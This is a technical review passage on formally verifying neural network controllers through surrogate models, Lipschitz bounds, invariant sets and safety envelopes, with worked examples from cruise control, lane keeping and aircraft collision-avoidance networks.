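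Feedback is therefore the most effective remedy, although the corrections use part of the actuator's range. Alsmeier and colleagues also warn that adding a feedback law helps only if someone proves that it makes errors contract. In distillation, if neither the surrogate's closed loop nor the network's contracts in any convenient norm, the tube will grow whatever the engineer does.

### Splitting the state space

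A global Lipschitz constant describes the steepest place in the region. An engineer who divides the region into pieces can use a local constant for each, so only the steep pieces need closely spaced samples.

Predictive controllers are well suited to this because they often run an actuator at its limit, where the action does not change. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) gives the example of a mass pushed along a line by a limited force. The force is at its limit on 72% of the invariant set, so the predictive controller's Lipschitz constant is zero there. A network that imitates the controller well may still have small wiggles in those areas, so its constant has to be bounded separately.

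Splitting also makes it possible to use several simple surrogates, which raised the pendulum's figure from 6% to 41%. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Alsmeier and colleagues leave splitting to future work.

### Error bounds that shrink near the target

Global constants also distort proofs that the system settles near its target. For linear plants, Li and You use the predictive controller's optimal cost v as a Lyapunov function. For the mass on a line, its global Lipschitz constant is 273. But v behaves roughly like the square of the distance from the target, so it is almost flat near the target. Li and You prove the sharper bound

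|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ c₀ · max(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖,

in which the slope shrinks with the distance from the target.

For a network whose deviation is at most ε = 0.0009, the global constant guarantees convergence to the set where v ≤ 4.37. The sharper bound guarantees v ≤ 0.63, a set about 2.6 times smaller across. The sharper bound's advantage grows as the network improves, because its level is proportional to ε², while the global constant's is proportional to ε. With a tenth of the deviation, the levels would be about 0.006 for the sharper bound and 0.44 for the global constant. But at ε = 0.0078, the largest deviation the theorem permits, the global constant would give the slightly smaller set.

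The same example contains another bound that is correct but of no practical use. Li and You derive a network size that is always sufficient for a given ε, and for the mass on a line it comes to about 10¹⁵ parameters. They then trained a network with 177 parameters and used mixed-integer programs to prove that it meets the ε bound. An engineer who relied on the size formula would have wrongly concluded that the problem was impractical.

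They also let ε depend on the state. Far from the target, where v falls quickly, the network can deviate more without stopping the descent, so their bound is proportional to the distance from the target, with a floor close to the target and a ceiling far away. To meet this bound, they multiply the network's output by a factor that is small near the target. This would make the function the network has to learn steeper there, so they also stretch the network's input by a matching amount.

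They tested the idea on six connected masses with 12 state variables and three actions. For each of two target sizes, they trained one network for a uniform bound and another with the scaling. All four networks have 77,187 parameters.

| Target radius | Network | Test states within the bound | Largest error | Distance from target at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | uniform | 99.9% | 0.011 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
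| 0.1 | scaled | 99.9% | 0.09 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | uniform | 0.02% | 0.008 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | scaled | 99.4% | 0.18 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the small target, the uniform network is almost never accurate enough, while the scaled network nearly always is. But the scaled networks make much larger errors far from the target. Their largest errors, 0.09 and 0.18, exceed the ceiling of 0.051, so neither scaled network has a valid guarantee, although no simulated run left the invariant set.

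The scaling is also designed for settling, not safety. In the scalar example, the network has to be most accurate at the edge of the interval to stay safe, but at the centre to settle close to the target. An engineer who needs both should calculate both limits and use the smaller one in each state.

### Smoother surrogates

Lipschitz constants appear in many of these bounds, so it is natural to train for small ones. *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an early example, combines two existing controllers by reinforcement learning and distils the combination into a single network. During distillation, it randomly switches between ordinary imitation and training on inputs shifted in the direction that increases the error most. It also penalises large weights. Both measures tend to make the student network less sensitive to small changes in the state.

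Compared with plain distillation, this reduced the bound on the student's Lipschitz constant from 20.5 to 7.6 for an oscillator, from 12.1 to 7.1 for a system with three state variables, and from 126.1 to 72.5 for cart-pole. To verify a student, Wang and colleagues approximate it by polynomials and add the approximation error to the disturbance set. Approximating a smoother student takes simpler polynomials and fewer pieces. For the oscillator, computing an invariant set took about 32 minutes with the smoother student instead of 11 hours with the plainly distilled one, and the set was larger. For the three-variable system, the verifier crashed after 12 steps with the plainly distilled student but finished all 15 steps within minutes with the smoother one.

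The smoother students also controlled the systems about as well as those trained by plain distillation. In simulations from 500 random starts, they kept the three systems safe in 98.8%, 99.0% and 98.6% of runs, compared with 98.4%, 97.6% and 99.0% for the others. Wang and colleagues do not report how closely the students imitate the combined controller, and they don't need to, because they run the student itself. An engineer who wants to transfer the proof back to the original controller needs to know the imitation error, which smoothing can increase.

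There is a simple limit on how well a smooth surrogate can imitate a steep network. Suppose the network's action changes by Δ between two states a distance h apart. A surrogate with Lipschitz constant ℓ can change by at most ℓ·h between them, so in at least one of the two states the deviation is at least

(Δ − ℓ·h) / 2.

If the network's output switches from −1 to 1 over an input distance of 0.1, a surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 7.6 must differ from the network by at least 0.62 somewhere, however long it is trained. The engineer can calculate this minimum error from a few runs of the network and compare it with the tolerance before training any surrogate.

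Smoothing can also reduce the tolerance. In the scalar example, let the network be u = −0.7x and the surrogate u = −s·x, with s between 0.2 and 0.7. The deviation on the interval from −1 to 1 is at most 0.7 − s, and the surrogate's tolerance is s − 0.2. Reducing s increases the deviation and lowers the tolerance by the same amount. The proof transfers when s is at least 0.45. Below that, the surrogate is smoother and still safe, but its proof no longer covers the network.

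### Fixing the tolerance first

Many of these failures come from training first and checking the bounds afterwards. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz bound to design the dataset so that the error stays within a chosen limit. The 2026 method of Alsmeier and colleagues extends this to the whole design. The engineer chooses ε, designs a predictive controller that tolerates it, sets limits on both Lipschitz constants, calculates the sample spacing, and only then trains the final network. The limit on the network's Lipschitz constant has to be high enough for good imitation, as it was in the four-variable reactor example.

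Hertneck and colleagues suggest first choosing how much of the safe set the engineer is willing to give up, then using their formulas to calculate the largest permitted action error. For their reactor, giving up at most half of the state limits would allow an error of about 0.02 if only the state limits mattered. The actuator and the terminal region reduce this further, and the network should be trained to meet the smallest of these error bounds.

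In the drone example, a pilot network trained on 20,814 points had a largest error of 1.99 newtons, so Alsmeier and colleagues set ε to 3. The final dataset had 1,231,052 points, about 59 times as many, yet the largest error fell only to 1.92 newtons. If they had checked the terminal region before setting ε, they would have found a limit of about 0.3 newtons. They would then have known from the pilot run that they needed a more accurate network or a different predictive controller rather than more data.

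In distillation, where the network is fixed, a practical approach is to distil a few small surrogates, measure their deviations from the network at sampled states, and then look for a surrogate of similar accuracy whose tolerance is several times larger. Sampling gives only a lower bound on the maximum deviation, so if a surrogate's sampled deviation already exceeds its tolerance, the engineer can discard it without running a verifier.

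## What the surrogate adds to a direct check of the network

A guaranteed deviation bound requires analyzing the network over the whole set S, which is the kind of calculation the surrogate was supposed to avoid. A serious objection is that once the engineer knows S, a verifier can check directly whether the network's own closed loop takes every state in S to a state in S. If it does, the network is safe for all time from every start in S, and the proof needs neither a surrogate nor a deviation bound.

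### The direct check is at least as strong

The direct check tests whether

f(x, π_N(x)) + w ∈ S for every x in S and every w in W.

If the transfer succeeds, S is a robust invariant set for the network by the invariance theorem. The direct condition therefore holds at every state in S, and an exact verifier will confirm it. The argument applies to each state separately. At any state in S where the deviation is within the surrogate's tolerance, the network's next state lies in S.

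A network can pass the direct check even when the surrogate's safety proof does not transfer to it. In the scalar example, the network u = −1.3x passes the direct check on the interval from −1 to 1, but it deviates too much from the surrogate u = −0.7x for the proof to transfer.

An exact direct check of the network also succeeds whenever the tube argument does. Let R_k be the surrogate's reachable set at step k, and let T_k be R_k widened by r(k). Every state x in T_k is within r(k) of some state s in R_k. By the recursion for r, the network's next state from x and the surrogate's next state from s are at most r(k+1) apart. The surrogate's next state is in R_{k+1}, so the network's is in T_{k+1}. An engineer who has the widened tube can therefore check directly, one step at a time, that the network takes each T_k into T_{k+1}.

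The direct check does not necessarily take more computation either. For a linear plant, a polytope S and a network with rectified linear units, a solver maximises h·(Ax + Bπ_N(x)) over S for each face h·x ≤ c of S. The check succeeds for that face if this maximum plus the largest contribution from the disturbance is at most c. Each mixed-integer program has the same binary variables for the network's neurons as the program that finds the network's largest deviation from the surrogate, but none for the surrogate. However, S may have hundreds of faces, each with its own program, while finding the largest deviation takes only two programs if the action is a scalar.

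Teichrib (2026), in *Neural Networks for Control*, develops both kinds of analysis and describes a case in which only the direct one works. Two predictive controllers with different settings can both stabilise the same plant. If a network reproduces one of them exactly but the engineer compares it with the other, its deviation may be far above the tolerance even though the network stabilises the plant.

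### Where the surrogate can still help

The direct check requires S, and finding it may be the hard part. Suppose a network applies u = −0.7x near the centre, but its action never exceeds 0.14 in size. From x = 1 the next state is 1.06, so the direct check fails on the full interval. On a smaller interval from −r to r, with r above 0.2, the surrogate u = −0.7x has a tolerance of 0.5r and the deviation is 0.7r − 0.14. The proof therefore transfers for r up to 0.7, which is also the largest r for which the network is safe. But an engineer could find the same limit by trying the direct check on intervals of different lengths.

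With more state variables, S also needs the right shape. A simple surrogate is a good source of candidates because the algorithms for linear closed loops apply to it, but there are other sources. Teichrib starts from the safe set, computes a polytope containing every state the network can reach in one step, discards the part outside the safe set, and repeats this until the network keeps the state inside the remaining set. In one example with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.15, this gives an invariant box covering 75% of the safe set. The method uses mixed-integer programs, and Teichrib names their running time as an obstacle to wider use. Harapanahalli and Coogan avoid the search by training the network and its invariant polytope together, but this doesn't work for a network that is already trained. For such a network, it makes sense to take S from the surrogate and verify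 it directly, without computing ε.

Another possible advantage is that the deviation bound can be reused, because it depends on the two controllers and the region where they are compared, but not on the plant, the disturbances or the safe set. Suppose the network is within 0.1 of u = −0.7x on the interval from −1 to 1, and wear changes the plant from x⁺ = 1.2x + u to x⁺ = 1.4x + u. The surrogate's closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.7x and its tolerance falls to 0.3. This is still above 0.1, so the network is safe on the worn plant and doesn't have to be analysed again, whereas a direct check would have to be repeated with the network in it.

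The surrogate saves the most time on tubes, because a direct analysis involves the network at every step. In the cruise control example of Xiang and Shao, it saved about 11 seconds per tube. If the deviation bound took an hour to compute, the surrogate would make up that time after about 320 tubes. An engineer who tests many scenarios, horizons or obstacle positions could realistically compute that many. The saving matters much less when an invariant set is available, since a single direct check then covers every horizon.

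Retraining the network is a weaker argument for the surrogate, because both methods then need only one new analysis of the network. The surrogate's proof remains valid, so only the deviation bound has to be recomputed. S also remains valid, so only the direct check itself has to be repeated. A surrogate is therefore worth using when the plant or the specification changes often and the network does not.

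For image-based and other black-box networks, neither method can examine every state. The engineer can still observe the network's action u at a sampled state x and use the plant model to test whether f(x, u) + w lies in S for every w in W. By the proof above, every sample whose deviation is within the tolerance passes this test, and others may too. So the surrogate does not improve the statistics if S is known, but it may help if S is unknown, as it did in half of the combinations that Geng and colleagues tested.

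### What changes with an inexact verifier

The proof that the direct check is at least as strong assumes a verifier that never overestimates, but most fast verifiers do. Suppose the network is u = −0.65x and a crude verifier computes the range of each term separately. The state contributes up to 1.2 and the action up to 0.65, so its bound on the next state is 1.85 and the direct check fails, even though the true maximum is 0.55. The transfer can still succeed if a tool tracks the difference between the controllers and bounds it by 0.05. The surrogate's closed loop, x⁺ = 0.5x, gives a next state of at most 0.5, and adding the difference raises that to at most 0.55.

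This advantage disappears if the engineer computes the deviation just as crudely, by subtracting the separate ranges of the two controllers, which gives a bound of 1.35. The direct check improves if the verifier divides the interval. With three equal pieces, the crude method gives a next state of at most 0.983 and the check passes, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Verifiers that bound the network's output by linear functions of the state need fewer pieces because they keep some of the connection between state and action.

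The surrogate can also improve the direct check. The engineer can write the network's closed loop as x⁺ = 0.5x + d(x) and give the verifier the tracked difference d(x) instead of its maximum size. An S designed for a surrogate with a large tolerance also leaves room for the verifier's overestimates. If the surrogate tolerates errors of 0.5 and the network deviates by at most 0.05, the network's action could be off by another 0.45 without taking the state out of S. A maximal invariant set may have no room for error at its edge.

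### Proving a set of actions safe

The direct check combines a large network with the plant's equations, which may be nonlinear. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, make it manageable by breaking it into smaller problems. One natural way to divide it is to choose a set A(x) of permitted actions for each state and prove two statements:

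1. Any permitted action keeps the system in S, so f(x, u) + w ∈ S for every x in S, every u in A(x) and every w in W.
2. The network always chooses a permitted action, so π_N(x) ∈ A(x) for every x in S.

The first statement does not involve the network, and the second does not involve the plant. A surrogate with a tolerance is the special case in which A(x) is the set of actions within ε of π_S(x). If A(x) is instead the set of all actions that keep the next state in S, the second statement is the direct check.

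In the scalar example, the largest permitted set at x = 1 runs from −2.2 to −0.2. The ball around the action of u = −0.7x runs only from −1.2 to −0.2, so it excludes the stronger half of the safe corrections. The surrogate u = −1.2x, with its tolerance of 1, would permit the whole range. In general, though, no ball fits the permitted set exactly. A car following another may always brake harder but may accelerate only if there is enough room, so its permitted set extends much further toward braking. When actions are discrete, a ball is nearly useless, but an action set can list the safe choices in each state.

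Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE. Its control envelope is a controller that may choose freely among the permitted actions. The method starts with a proof that the envelope is safe, written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. The ModelPlex tool then derives a formula that is true only for permitted combinations of state and action. If the network satisfies this formula at every state in the envelope's invariant set, the safety proof also applies to the network.

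These formulas usually contain products and powers, whereas most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The paper's second method, Mosaic, replaces the curved boundaries with linear ones, which may cause false alarms but cannot cause a violation to be missed. When the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear. An exact solver then decides whether the violation is real, handling only the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons.

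The main test uses eight networks, one for each previous advisory, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. A straightforward expansion of the formulas could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000. The analysis covers encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, with up to 40 seconds until the two meet horizontally.

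| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
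| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the violations, the network first has the pilot climb, then reverses the advice, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. For the "do not climb" network, the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof needed the exact solver. The two positive results do not cover the advisory that no conflict exists. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also found violations for these two networks when the other aircraft climbs or descends.

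These networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest the researchers had verified. That is small by current standards but typical of networks that store a control strategy compactly. The method's other drawback is that someone has to write and prove the envelope. For aircraft and cars, the researchers could take it from earlier work. For a new plant, distilling a surrogate may be easier, though the engineer still has to prove the surrogate safe.

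### Computing the permitted actions for a car

For linear plants, an algorithm can replace the handwritten envelope with a controlled invariant set. This set contains the states from which some available action can always keep the system safe, whatever disturbances occur. The calculation uses only the plant and its limits, so the same set can be used for every controller.

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, used such sets to check seven cruise control and lane-keeping programs. They computed ten sets for cruise control, one per road curvature, which took 0.2 to 6 minutes each. They also computed 13 sets for lane keeping, one per speed, which took about half a minute each in the basic case. Both predictive controllers passed and the other five programs failed. One that failed was a neural cruise controller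 with 30 hidden neurons, which did not brake hard enough when the car in front slowed sharply. A general program checker ran out of time on this network, but the network verifier Marabou finished in a minute. The whole check took 21 minutes, most of it spent testing the surrounding code.

A lane-keeping controller often has a preview of how the road bends ahead, which changes the set of safe states. In an example from *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021), a car with a preview of the next five disturbances stays in its lane, while a car supervised without it leaves the lane at the second time step from the same starting state. If a check of the network ignores the preview, it requires every action to be safe for every bend that could follow, including bends the preview rules out.

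Researchers have built this preview into an invariant set and used that set to reduce the safety of neural lane-keeping controllers to constraints on their inputs and outputs. A network verifier then found violations in three controllers within minutes, even where a network performed as well as a predictive controller in normal driving. Including the preview led to fewer false alarms.

A violation in the largest controlled invariant set means the network has moved to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. But the network may never reach the state where it made that mistake. For example, the network with actions limited to 0.14 fails at x = 1 but is safe from every start between −0.7 and 0.7. To prove that, the engineer needs a smaller S suited to the network, and a surrogate can suggest one.

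### Envelopes that depend on exact actions

A safe envelope can leave no room for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. If p is its distance from the wall and T is the time between decisions, any speed v with 0 ≤ v ≤ p/T is safe. At the wall the only permitted speed is zero, so any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because repeated errors still move the robot forward. If the robot can reverse, it can correct these errors.

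They describe robustness as a game between a good player, the Demon, who chooses the action, and a bad player, the Angel, who chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. The envelope is robust if the Demon can always keep the system safe. For output errors in a set E, it is enough that A(x) ⊖ E is non-empty at every x in S, so that some action remains permitted after any error. The network must then choose its action from this smaller set. A surrogate with a positive tolerance automatically meets the robustness condition for errors up to that tolerance.

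The 2024 paper's envelope for cruise control failed this test. It allowed states in which full braking would only just avoid a crash, so the car had to brake at exactly its maximum rate in the most critical states. The earlier proof is still correct for exact arithmetic and perfect brakes, but it does not cover a real car. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope so that safety no longer depends on exact full braking, and proved that the new one is safe and robust. They then verified a network with 256 neurons for output errors of up to 1.0. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with about two minutes when assuming no output errors.

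The purpose of allowing for errors was to run the network on a chip that rounds its calculations. A tool called Daisy produced a rounded version whose output provably stays within 1.0 of the exact network's. The transfer argument applies again, with the exact network as the surrogate and the rounded program as the controller that runs on the plant. The surrogate is clearly worth using here because verifying rounded networks is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert note that existing tools for such networks cannot handle the constraints that the envelope produces. Rounding errors are comparatively easy to bound because the two versions perform the same calculation. A distilled decision tree calculates its output differently from its network, so bounding the deviation can take as much analysis of the network as the direct check.
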